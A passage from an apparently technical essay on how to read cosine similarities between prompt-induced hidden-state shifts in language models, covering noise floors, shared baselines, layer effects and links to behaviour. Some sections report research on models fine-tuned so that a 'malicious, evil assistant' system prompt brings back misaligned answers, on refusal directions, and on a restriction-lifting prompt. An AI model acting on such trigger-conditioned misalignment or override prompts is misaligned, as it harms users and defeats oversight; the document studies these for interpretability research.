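Using more questions doesn't help when the shared part comes from the content of a control sentence. If a researcher subtracts the shift for "The user prefers tea to coffee" from the shifts for both A and B, the effect of mentioning tea is subtracted from both, however many questions there are. If the three sentences have unrelated effects of equal size, the cosine again tends to 0.5. *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports a similar problem in gene experiments. In simulations, the more biased the control mean was, the better the average of all effects appeared to predict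 each single effect. Using different control sentences for A and B, or averaging over many control sentences, avoids this problem.

### A similarity that is real but general

Two shifts may also share the general effects of adding any sentence. Call these effects $g$, so that the shifts are $g + s_A$ and $g + s_B$. If $g$, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is 0.5, the same as in the artefact caused by noise in a shared baseline. Using separate baselines or enough data removes the artefact but not this similarity, which comes from the model. The similarity still isn't evidence of a special link between A and B, since every other added sentence would show it too.

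*Systema*, a framework for evaluating predictions about gene perturbation experiments, measures such general effects by taking the cosine between each perturbation's shift and the average shift over all perturbations. This similarity varied considerably across ten datasets and was high in two widely used ones. For prompts, one could average the shifts for many varied sentences and take the cosine of $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ with that average.

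Subtracting that average from each shift removes the general part, but it also biases the cosines downward if the average includes the shifts being compared. For $K$ unrelated shifts of equal length, the remainders have a mean cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ with one another. With four shifts that is −0.33, so a negative cosine after this step doesn't show that two instructions oppose each other. Computing the average from sentences that aren't part of the comparison avoids the bias.

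Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, shows both kinds of similarity in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli fed it recordings by ten speakers, 800 for each emotion, and subtracted the average state for neutral recordings from the average for angry, happy, sad and surprised ones. The resulting directions for different emotions looked very similar when each was built from all ten speakers. Building the two directions in a comparison from separate groups of five speakers reduced the cosines by about a third. Kuli attributes the difference to the speakers' voices, but the full directions also had neutral recordings in common, and splitting the speakers removed both overlaps at once.

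The split also provided a baseline, because each emotion's direction from one half could be compared with the same emotion's direction from the other. Anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. Happiness had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. The 0.60 between anger and surprise is therefore nearly as high as anger's cosine with itself, although it might look moderate on its own. Sadness was more distinct, and its cosine with itself exceeded its cosine with any other emotion by at least 0.58.

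A real common component remained after the split. Kuli computed the main direction that the four emotions share and removed it, which changed the cosine between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56. Steering with the rest of the anger direction then produced almost no anger, and an emotion classifier's average anger score fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Removing only half of the shared part raised the score to 0.29. The shared direction therefore contributed to angry speech, and treating all of it as contamination would have removed most of the effect.

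### The noise floor

Kuli's yardstick is a measured version of the noise floor. Despite its name, the noise floor is an upper limit on the average cosine similarity between two prompts' estimated shifts. Even if prompts A and B moved the hidden state in exactly the same direction, independent estimates of their shifts would have only this cosine similarity on average.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a formula for it. The formula applies to a difference between two groups of $n$ prompts each. The hidden states in each group have variance $\sigma^2$ around the group's mean in every dimension. The true difference between the means has length $\delta$, and $\rho = \delta/\sigma$ is that length in standard deviations.

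Now split the data in half and estimate the difference twice:

1. Each half has $n/2$ prompts per group, so a group mean has a noise variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ per dimension.
2. Subtracting one mean from the other adds their noise, which gives $4\sigma^2/n$ per dimension.
3. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the expected dot product of the two estimates is just $\delta^2$.
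4. The expected squared length of each estimate is larger, $\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n$, because noise in $d$ dimensions adds to it.

Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives

$$E[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

The result depends on $\kappa$, which increases with the number of prompts and the separation, and decreases with model width. The table gives several cases. Its last column gives the shared-baseline effect, derived the same way, which equals $1/(\kappa + 2)$ if A and B have unrelated true shifts of equal length, each estimated from all $n$ prompts.

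| $n$ | $d$ | $\rho$ | $\kappa$ | Same direction, two halves | Unrelated directions, shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,536 | 61.3 | 626 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| 89 | 1,536 | 61.3 | 218 | 0.982 | 0.005 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 4,096 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

In the last row, shifts estimated from two halves of the data for instruction A would have a cosine of 0.23, while the shifts for A and an unrelated instruction B, measured from a shared baseline, would have a cosine of 0.31. A researcher could easily conclude that A's shift is more similar to B's than to a second estimate of A's own.

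The top row comes from Varshney's measurements comparing harmful and harmless requests in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across six layers, $\rho$ was between 33 and 61, and the formula came within 0.0008 of the cosine between actual halves. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, vocabulary and much else, so their separation is large. Adding a sentence about working from home creates a subtler contrast, which may well belong in the lower rows.

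The formula changes for other designs. For two independent estimates that each use all $n$ prompts per group, the 4 becomes a 2, and the value in the last row rises from 0.23 to 0.38. For paired prompts, the noise comes from the spread of the individual shifts around their mean. If that spread has variance $\tau^2$ per dimension, the expected cosine between halves is $1/(1 + 2d\tau^2/(n\delta^2))$. Pairing cancels much of the variation between questions, so $\tau^2$ can be far smaller than the $2\sigma^2$ of the unpaired case, which raises the expected cosine.

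Noise makes a measured shift too long, which inflates the estimate of $\rho$. In one of Varshney's simulations, with 2,048 dimensions and 256 samples per group, the plain estimate of $\rho$ was 5.0 when the true value was 3.0, and 4.0 when the true value was 0.5. Subtracting the expected contribution of noise, $2d\sigma^2/n$, from the squared length of the full-sample estimate of the shift reduced these to 2.99 and 0.44.

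#### What the formula assumes

The derivation treats the activations as Gaussian with equal variance in all dimensions, and it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. Neither simplification is a serious restriction. In eleven simulated settings, the error was at most 0.0015. Unequal variances have little effect on the result, which depends only on the total variance $d\sigma^2$, but they make the cosine vary more from one split to the next.

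Independence between prompts is the assumption most likely to fail. Ten paraphrases of one question carry less information than ten different questions, and a random split will put paraphrases of the same question in both halves. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) shows the same problem in cell experiments, where many cells descend from the same ancestor. For disturbances with no effect, the correlation between random halves should have been near zero, but it rose from 0.08 to 0.24 as the number of cells grew, because each half contained relatives of the cells in the other. When the researchers put the two sources of cells in opposite halves, the shared signal was close to zero at every sample size. For prompts, the equivalent is to split by topic or template, as Kuli split by speaker.

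#### Reading a cosine against the floor

With the floor in hand, one can estimate what the cosine would be without noise. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the expected cosines between independent estimates of each shift, at the sample size used in the comparison, then

$$\cos_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}$$

A measured cosine of 0.5 with $r_A = r_B = 0.6$ suggests a true cosine of 0.83. Psychologists have used this correction for over a century. It is valid only if the errors in the two shifts are independent, and it becomes unstable when $r_A$ and $r_B$ are low, because it multiplies the sampling error along with the cosine.

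Varshney applies the floor to a published cosine of 0.996 between a language model's refusal direction and the same direction in a compressed copy. The original study took this as a sign that the direction had survived compression, but did not report how many prompts it used. With 512 prompts per group, the floor could be as high as 0.997, in which case a cosine of 0.996 would not be evidence that the direction survived. In Varshney's own test, compressing the weights to 4 bits gave a direction with a cosine of 0.965 to the original. Directions computed from random halves of the data within the compressed model had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so compression had probably rotated the direction.

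At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, well above the 0.983 between halves. It could be this high because both directions came from the same prompts and so contained nearly the same noise. Likewise, if shifts A and B come from the same questions, their cosine can exceed the noise floor even if the shifts aren't especially similar, which is another reason to measure them on separate questions.

The noise floor can be high even when an instruction's effect is inconsistent across questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures consistency by the average cosine between each item's shift and the mean shift. If individual shifts have a typical cosine of only 0.2 with the true mean direction, the mean shifts from two halves of a 500-question set still have a cosine of about 0.91 with each other. The mean is then well measured, but its direction accounts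 for only 4% of the squared length of a typical shift.

### Comparing across layers

So far, both shifts have come from the same layer, but the direction for a given contrast changes from layer to layer. Kocielnik and colleagues compared each of their risk-taking directions with its own version at other layers. The absolute cosine was about 0.5 between versions two layers apart, and it was near chance at eight layers apart in all four models. The exception was the direction built from answers the model wrote in a risk-seeking persona, which kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself even across 14 to 16 layers.

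Vectors from different layers share coordinates, but the same content can occupy different directions at different depths, so a low cosine between a shift at layer 10 and one at layer 18 is expected even if both came from the same instruction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) nevertheless compares vectors across layers, on the grounds that the residual stream is a running sum and its vectors share one space. In one of its comparisons, several vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, while a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of them. The difference in layer alone might explain this. The paper also computes vectors at a common middle layer, where the average cosines between vectors for different cues were 0.71 to 0.88 in three models.

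To summarise several layers, it is better to compute the cosine within each layer and then average the cosines than to average each shift over layers first and take one cosine. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the two methods gave results that differed by a factor of about eight. They attribute the difference to rotation across layers, which means that averaging the shifts combines nearly perpendicular vectors and destroys the relationship.

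Rotation alone can't explain the gap, however. If both directions had length one at every layer and were perpendicular to everything at other layers, the products between layers would vanish and the two conventions would agree. The gap must therefore come from products between different layers, or from signs. Kocielnik and colleagues averaged absolute cosines, so a pair with a cosine of 0.4 in half the layers and −0.4 in the other half would score 0.4 by their convention and about zero by the alternative. The within-layer convention is still better, because products between layers have no clear meaning and, for raw shifts, any layer with unusually long shifts would dominate the averaged vector. However, the signs should be reported too.

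Even a properly computed average over layers can obscure how the cosine changes from layer to layer. In the same study, the similarity between directions from similar constructions rose over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Directions that changed behaviour stayed nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-reports throughout. Plotting the cosine at every layer shows these patterns and takes no extra computation.

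### What the cosine leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores length. If a mild version of instruction A moved the hidden state in the same direction as A but only a tenth as far, the cosine between the two shifts would be 1, even though their effects on the output would probably be very different.

The size of the part that doesn't align also depends on the lengths of the shifts. Suppose two shifts have a cosine of 0.9 and $\delta_A$ is three times as long as $\delta_B$. The component of $\delta_A$ perpendicular to $\delta_B$ is then $3\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 1.3$ times as long as $\delta_B$. So despite the high cosine, $\delta_A$ includes a movement that is absent from $\delta_B$ and larger than $\delta_B$ itself.

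*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) directly compared distance and cosine as measures of how far hidden states moved from one generated token to the next, and tested whether this movement predicted a correct final answer. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. MATH-500 and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems. The models are reasoning models, which write out a long solution before answering.

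| Problems | Model | Distance | Cosine similarity | Cosine, ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Furuya and Tanimura's scores show that length carries information the cosine lacks, but that the loss from using the cosine is modest. This is weaker than their own conclusion, that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement and not in its direction. A larger distance means more movement but a larger cosine means less, so a cosine score far below 0.5 is informative once one reverses the ranking. After that reversal, distance scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher than the cosine on MATH-500 and slightly lower on GSM8K. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B,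 which isn't a reasoning model, the pattern was the opposite, and on MATH-500 the cosine scored 0.69 without reversal while distance scored 0.37.

Distance isn't a pure measure of length either. The squared distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos(u, v)$$

so it mixes both lengths with the angle. For two shifts, it is clearer to give the cosine and the two lengths separately, after correcting the lengths for noise.

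### What to report with a cosine

A reader can judge a cosine between two shifts if the following accompany it:

- the signed value at every layer, and any average over layers only in addition;
- whether the two shifts share questions, baseline runs or control sentences, and the value when they share none;
- the cosine between independent halves for each shift, how many questions went into it, and whether the halves were split by question, topic or template;
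- if there are no such halves, at least $n$, $d$ and an estimate of $\kappa$;
- the cosines between unrelated added sentences at the same layer and position, with their 95th percentile;
- the raw and the standardised value, the participation ratio, and the largest entry's share of the variance;
- the cosine of each shift with the average shift for many varied sentences;
- the lengths of both shifts, corrected for noise;
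- an interval from resampling whole questions, or whole topics if the questions come in groups;
- for a value close to the noise floor, the words "no difference detected" instead of "the same direction", unless a test against a margin fixed in advance supports the stronger claim.

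## When aligned shifts go with similar outputs, and when they do not

Two prompts can shift the hidden state in nearly the same direction and still change the output differently. Studies so far conflict on whether aligned shifts usually go with similar outputs, partly because researchers differ in what they count as behaviour. Some measure what a model does under each prompt. Others add a prompt's mean shift to the hidden states as a steering vector and measure the effect, which is evidence about the vector and only indirectly about the prompt.

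### Hidden states that predict returning behaviour

The strongest evidence that internal similarity predicts behaviour comes from Kwon and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The 7-billion-parameter models then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious one. Kwon and colleagues tested 18 system prompts, including these two, to find out what makes a prompt bring the behaviour back.

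To score each system prompt, they ran it with a set of questions, took the cosine between the hidden state at the last prompt token and the average state from training, and averaged over the questions. To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight other questions and had another model judge them. A second experiment tested 20 system prompts on models trained to answer in capital letters under the system prompt "You always capitalize your responses." For comparison, a text-embedding model scored how similar each prompt's text was to the training prompt. The table gives rank correlations between the similarity scores and behaviour across system prompts.

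| Behaviour | Model | Layer | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7B | 16 of 28 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14B | 32 of 48 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 27 of 28 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 47 of 48 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

For misaligned answers, the advantage over text similarity is less certain than it looks, because there are only 18 prompts. Rough 95% intervals are 0.71 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.89 and 0.27 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.67. Kwon and colleagues averaged over five training datasets, but this doesn't narrow the intervals much, since the same prompts appear in each.

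For capital letters the gap is much larger, but the text baseline is weak. The 20 prompts include "Do not write in uppercase" and "Use lowercase only", which have the same topic as the training prompt but the opposite meaning. They also include requests to write like a town crier or a royal herald, which barely resemble the training prompt but suggest shouting. An embedding model probably scores the lowercase prompts as more similar to the training prompt, which would explain the negative correlations. A person reading the prompts would do better, so a fairer baseline would use a language model to predict from the text how often each prompt produces capitals.

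Kwon and colleagues used the layer with the highest observed correlation. This choice favours hidden-state similarity, though it is unlikely to produce correlations near 0.9 on its own. For capital letters, the chosen layer was the last in the network or next to it. Similarity there partly measures whether the model is about to start its answer in capitals, so a prediction from this layer is less surprising than one from a middle layer.

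The scores also compare hidden states, not shifts. Write the states under a test prompt and in training as $m + \delta_t$ and $m + \delta_{\text{ref}}$, where $m$ is a large component that all prompts share. If the shifts are short compared with $m$ and perpendicular to it, then

$$\cos(m + \delta_t,\; m + \delta_{\text{ref}}) \approx 1 - \frac{\|\delta_t - \delta_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\|m\|^2}$$

The cosine between states therefore ranks prompts by the distance between shifts, which depends on length as well as direction. A shift in exactly the reference direction but a tenth as long would score about the same as a full-length shift with a cosine of 0.6 to the reference. This sensitivity to length may help the prediction, since a weak shift will usually have a weak effect, but it means the correlations in the table don't apply to the cosine between shifts.

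The size of the change in hidden states can predict behaviour even if the measure ignores the direction of the shift. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 chat models with 20 system prompts and measured the change at each layer with centred kernel alignment, which compares how the tokens in a text relate to each other in two sets of activations. Models in which the prompts changed more layers also changed their wording more (rank correlation 0.76). But the pattern of change across layers was nearly identical for prompts that forbid harmful content and a prompt that lifts all restrictions (correlation 0.997).

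Usama and Chang conclude that these opposite instructions engage the same computational pathways, but the measure can't establish that. It subtracts the average over tokens before comparing, so adding the same vector to every token's activation doesn't change the result. Two prompts could therefore shift all tokens in opposite directions and still have the same profile.

### Agreement among individual shifts

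Braun and colleagues tested whether a steering vector works better when the individual shifts within a single contrast agree with one another. For each of 36 behaviours, they computed a mean shift from 250 items and added it to the hidden states on 500 others. They then measured the change in the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour over the answer that doesn't. Behaviours with a higher average cosine between individual shifts and their mean had larger steering effects, and steering moved the log-odds the wrong way on fewer items.

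*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which extends this work, reports that steering still moved 29% to 43% of items in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. For the six behaviours that responded best, 9.5% to 22.5% of items moved the wrong way, and the average effect was 2.1 to 3.2 logits. For the six that responded worst, about half of the items moved the wrong way.

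The length of the added vector may explain some of the relationship between agreement and effect size. If the individual shifts all have the same length, their average cosine with the mean shift equals the mean's length divided by theirs, so the mean is shorter relative to the individual shifts when they agree less. Braun and colleagues mostly added the mean without rescaling it. The individual shifts were about twice as long as the mean for the best behaviours and more than four times as long for the worst, so the worst behaviours received a weaker push. Rescaling all vectors to the same length would test this explanation. It is less convincing for the items that moved the wrong way, because a weak push in a helpful direction should still help a little.

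Vectors with similar average effects can also differ on individual items. Vectors built with different prompt types tended to succeed on the same behaviours, with correlations across behaviours above 0.8 for many pairs of types. On individual items, the correlations varied widely, and vectors from one prompt type were negatively correlated with many of the others.

Instructions A ("The user prefers working from home") and B ("When in doubt, answer Yes") could easily differ in this way, because reversing the question should reverse A's effect but not B's. If half of the test questions ask whether home is better than the office and half ask the reverse, any part of A's shift towards Yes would largely cancel in the mean, even though A affects every answer. If all the questions ask whether home is better, the mean shifts for A and B could look much more alike. The cosine therefore depends on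 the mix of questions, so researchers should use the same mix when they measure behaviour.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how much of a prompt's effect a mean shift leaves out. They took pairs of prompts such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" and fitted maps from the hidden states under one prompt to those under the other. They then replaced the hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, using texts and images that were not used in fitting. Adding the mean shift brought the answers closer to those under the second prompt. An affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a vector, brought them closer still. The affine map was also the simplest they tried that nearly recovered how the second prompt grouped the items, for example by emotion. The shift that matters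 for such tasks varies from item to item, and a cosine between two mean shifts does not measure this variation.

### Aligned vectors with different effects

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a large, direct test of whether cosine similarity predicts steering. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms or naming capital cities. In each of six models, the mean shift for a template was the average hidden state with worked examples minus the average without them. Nadaf then added the shift from one template to prompts in another and recorded how often the model answered correctly. If alignment predicts behaviour, a shift should transfer best to templates whose own shifts point the same way.

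Among shifts for the same task, a higher cosine barely helped predict which would transfer to other templates. The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variance in accuracy, and adding the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Many pairs with a cosine above 0.8 had an accuracy below 40%. How well a shift worked on its own template was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 with accuracy on the others. Since every comparison was between templates for the same task, the results don't show that a shift from an unrelated task would work equally well.

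Nadaf's data also show that pooling tasks can mislead. A preliminary study of three tasks found a correlation of −0.57 between alignment and transfer, but this came from differences between tasks, since steering hardly worked on two of them. Across 12 tasks, the pooled correlations were only between −0.20 and 0.13. In one Mistral model, the pooled correlation was negative even though the average correlation within tasks was 0.14. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups are combined.

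*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* may be a simple but weaker counterexample. It tests whether steering can make models mention, in their reasoning, a hint towards a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, vectors built from different question sets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, far above the level for random directions. Steering had almost no effect on two of the sets. On the third, it raised the rate of mentioning the hint by 5 percentage points, which isn't clearly different from zero.

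Most of these cosines compare vectors from different layers. The only two vectors from the same layer had a cosine of 0.46. The researchers also chose each layer by how well a classifier performed there on test data, and on some question sets the classifiers did only modestly better than chance. The vectors may therefore have represented the behaviour poorly, and may be aligned only because they share content unrelated to it.

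The paper's transfer experiments are more informative. When the researchers applied a vector in a new setting, its effect correlated with the effect of that setting's own vector at 0.97 across question sets and 0.87 across types of hint. Its correlation with the vector's effect in the setting where it was built was only 0.22 and 0.11. The effect therefore depended mostly on where the researchers applied the vector. The higher correlations are inflated because both effects came from the same questions and unsteered runs. When the researchers used separate halves of the questions, these correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.41, partly because smaller samples are noisier.

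Steering vectors can also have similar effects without being aligned. The same paper compares vectors from mean differences with vectors found by gradient descent, and at the same layer the cosines between them were within 0.04 of zero. On one question set, MMLU, vectors built in all four ways raised the rate at which the largest model mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. But the cosines come from another question set, where the mean-difference vector raised the rate by only 6 points, with an interval of plus or minus 9. The vectors that Braun and colleagues built from seven prompt types are better evidence, because they had similar average effects despite some very low cosines.

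### The same answers from different attention heads

If two prompts lead to the same answer, it is natural to assume that the model represents the task in the same way under both. Davidson and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had introduced for tasks specified by worked examples. Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions and applied it to about 50 simple tasks. A function vector is a sum of outputs from a few attention heads, and adding it to the hidden states can make a model perform the task without examples or instructions. To build one, researchers:

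1. Run the model on prompts that specify the task and that it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Write uninformative versions of the prompts. For worked examples, they shuffle the answers so that they no longer match the questions. For instructions, they substitute text of similar length and probability, such as a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.
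3. Run the model on the uninformative prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Select the 20 heads with the largest average rise across tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

Unlike a mean shift, a function vector has no baseline subtracted from it, and it leaves out most of what the model adds to the hidden state. The cosine between two function vectors therefore isn't the cosine between two shifts.

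In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, ten worked examples and the best instructions both gave an accuracy of about 85%, but only four of the top 20 heads were the same. Two random sets of 20 heads in this model would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap is greater than expected by chance. The count also depends on how many top heads are compared. Individual heads had smaller effects for instructions, which suggests that the total effect is spread across more heads and that the top 20 account for less of it.

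Davidson and colleagues then added both function vectors at once. In three of their four main models, this gave higher accuracy than either vector alone, as one would expect if the vectors contained different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain came from making a larger shift. They also combined the heads chosen for one kind of prompt with outputs recorded under the other. Accuracy fell in both directions, but usually less when they used the instruction heads with outputs from worked examples.

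So for instructions A and B, an equal rise in the log-odds of Yes is weak evidence that the same heads produced it. A partial overlap in the top heads also doesn't prove that there is no common representation. Davidson and colleagues point out that they can only show that their method didn't find one.

### How to test whether alignment predicts behaviour

Testing whether sentences whose shifts align with $\delta_A$ also raise the log-odds of Yes requires several dozen added sentences. Some should paraphrase A, some should use similar words with a different meaning, and some should be irrelevant. The test should exclude instruction A, because including the reference prompt adds a point where both similarity and behaviour are high almost by design. Kwon and colleagues included the training prompt among their 18 prompts.

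For each sentence $t$, compute one alignment score and one behaviour score:

$$x_t = \cos(\bar\delta_t, \bar\delta_A), \qquad y_t = \text{average change in the log-odds of Yes}$$

The result is the rank correlation between $x_t$ and $y_t$ across sentences. $\bar\delta_A$, the other shifts and the behaviour scores should each come from a separate set of questions with its own baseline runs. Otherwise, an unusual question or baseline affects both $x_t$ and $y_t$ and can create a correlation, as in the transfer experiments above. The three sets should still have the same mix of question types.

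**Choosing the layer.** With 18 sentences and no real relationship, the rank correlation at one layer has a standard deviation of about 0.24, and the highest correlation among ten independent layers would average about 0.37. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the inflation from picking the best layer is harder to calculate, but it is easy to avoid by choosing the layer on one group of sentences and reporting the correlation on another. Using new questions with the same sentences isn't enough, because any chance pattern among those sentences will probably reappear.

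**Comparing with simpler predictors.** Text similarity is the obvious baseline, along with a language model's guess from the wording and the length of the shift. A partial correlation estimates what alignment adds to a baseline $z$:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

For misaligned answers in the 7B model, the two predictors have correlations of 0.89 and 0.67. If the correlation between the predictors were 0.6, a hypothetical value, the partial correlation for the first would be 0.82. If the sentences fall into groups, such as statements about the user and commands about the answer, the correlation should also be computed within each group to rule out the pooling effect in Nadaf's data.

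**Estimating the uncertainty.** Sampling more answers makes $y_t$ more precise for each sentence but doesn't show how other sentences would behave, so the interval should come from resampling whole sentences, each with all its questions and answers. Resampling also gives an interval for the difference between two predictors, which is more useful than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. With 60 sentences instead of 18, the rough interval around a correlation of 0.89 would shrink from 0.71–0.96 to 0.82–0.94.

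Treating related measurements as independent can make the uncertainty look far too small. For a pooled correlation of −0.20 in one model, Nadaf reports a p-value of about $10^{-96}$. Each model had 672 pairs of templates, and a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about $10^{-7}$ even if the pairs were independent. The calculation must therefore have counted each pair several times, presumably once per layer. The pairs aren't independent either, since they come from only 96 templates, each appearing in 14 pairs. Resampling templates within each task, or whole tasks if the conclusion is meant to cover new tasks, would give a more realistic confidence interval.

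## From a final-layer shift to a change in probability

We can calculate the effect of a shift after the last layer exactly, which helps us see why two shifts with a high cosine similarity can have different effects, and what a comparison of shifts would have to include to reflect that difference.

### The exact link to log-odds

Once the model has normalised the last hidden state, only the unembedding and the softmax remain. Write $y = N(h_L)$ for the normalised state and $w_t$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$, so that the token's logit is $w_t \cdot y$. If a change of prompt moves $y$ by $\delta$, each logit changes by $w_t \cdot \delta$. The log-odds of token $a$ over token $b$ is a difference of logits, so it changes by

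$$\Delta \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta$$

This holds for shifts of any size. The vector $w_a - w_b$ is the readout direction for the two tokens. Instruction A in the running example added 1.61 to the log-odds of Yes over No, so the dot product of its shift with the readout direction must be 1.61, whatever else the shift contains.

If every question has the same two answer tokens, the identity also holds for averages, so the dot product of the mean shift with the readout direction is the average change in log-odds. In a multiple-choice test where the right answer is sometimes "A" and sometimes "C", the readout direction changes from question to question, so the mean shift doesn't determine the average effect. The identity also fails if "Yes", "yes" and "YES" all count as the same answer, because the logarithm of a sum of probabilities isn't linear in $y$.

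Sometimes one readout direction works for many word pairs. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, studied word pairs that differ in a single concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. If the differences between the unembedding rows point in the same direction for all such pairs, a shift's dot product with that direction gives its effect on every pair, up to a positive factor for each. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the differences lined up at least roughly for 26 of the 27 concepts tested, all except the relation between a thing and its part.

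### From log-odds to probabilities

To get from logits to probabilities, start from $\ln p_i = z_i - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$. Multiplying through by $p_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\,(\mathbb{1}_{i=j} - p_j)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{i=j}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. For a small shift, adding up the effects of all the logits gives

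$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,(w_i - \bar w)\cdot\delta, \qquad \bar w = \sum_t p_t\, w_t$$

A token therefore gains probability if its logit rises by more than the average logit does, with each token weighted by its current probability.

Because of the factor $p_i$, the effect of a given logit change on a token's probability depends on that token's starting probability. The table shows the effect of adding 1 to one token's log-odds against all others, which multiplies its odds by $e \approx 2.72$.

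| Probability before | Probability after | Change | Change predicted by the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.061 | 0.090 |

The log-odds of Yes over No can rise while the probability of Yes falls. Suppose a shift adds 1.61 to the logit of Yes in the baseline of the running example and leaves all other logits unchanged. The probability of Yes rises from 0.40 to 0.77. If the shift also adds 4 to the logit of every token except Yes and No, the log-odds of Yes over No still rises by 1.61, but the probability of Yes falls to 0.25 because those other tokens now have a total probability of 0.69. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, criticize earlier work on steering, including the 2023 paper, for judging success by differences between logits.

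Log-odds are the best unit for comparing effects across questions with different starting probabilities, as long as the total probability of the two answers is reported with them. But they can make a trivial change look large. Going from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than instruction A did. Probability is better for reporting how often users will see an answer. KL divergence is useful when the answer isn't limited to two tokens, or for measuring how much a shift changes the prediction overall. However, it doesn't show the direction of the change. From a probability of 0.50, raising and lowering the log-odds by 1 both give a divergence of 0.12.

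Nonlinearity also matters when someone applies only part of a shift. Halfway between two normalised states, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" 80%, "the" 19.9% and "Berlin" 0.1%, and another prompt swaps the two cities' probabilities. At the midpoint, "the" has 78% and each city has 11%. In a real model, Park and colleagues (2026) found that words such as "the" and "called" gained probability between contexts that predicted Paris and contexts that predicted Berlin. A half-strength shift can therefore produce answers that are unlikely under either prompt.

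### High cosine, opposite effects

Suppose that hidden states have two entries and the readout direction for Yes over No is (1, 0).

| Shifts | Cosine | Changes in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 0.98 | +1 and −1 |
| (1, 10) and (1, −10) | −0.98 | +1 and +1 |

The shifts in the first pair are almost parallel, but one makes Yes more likely and the other makes it less likely. The shifts in the second pair point in almost opposite directions but have the same effect on the answer. In both pairs, the shifts' second entries largely determine the cosine but don't affect the choice between Yes and No, though they may well affect other tokens.

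How high would a cosine have to be to rule this out? Let $r$ be the cosine between $\delta_A$ and the readout direction, and suppose it is positive. Then $\delta_B$ is certain to change the log-odds in the same direction only if

$$\cos(\delta_A, \delta_B) > \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

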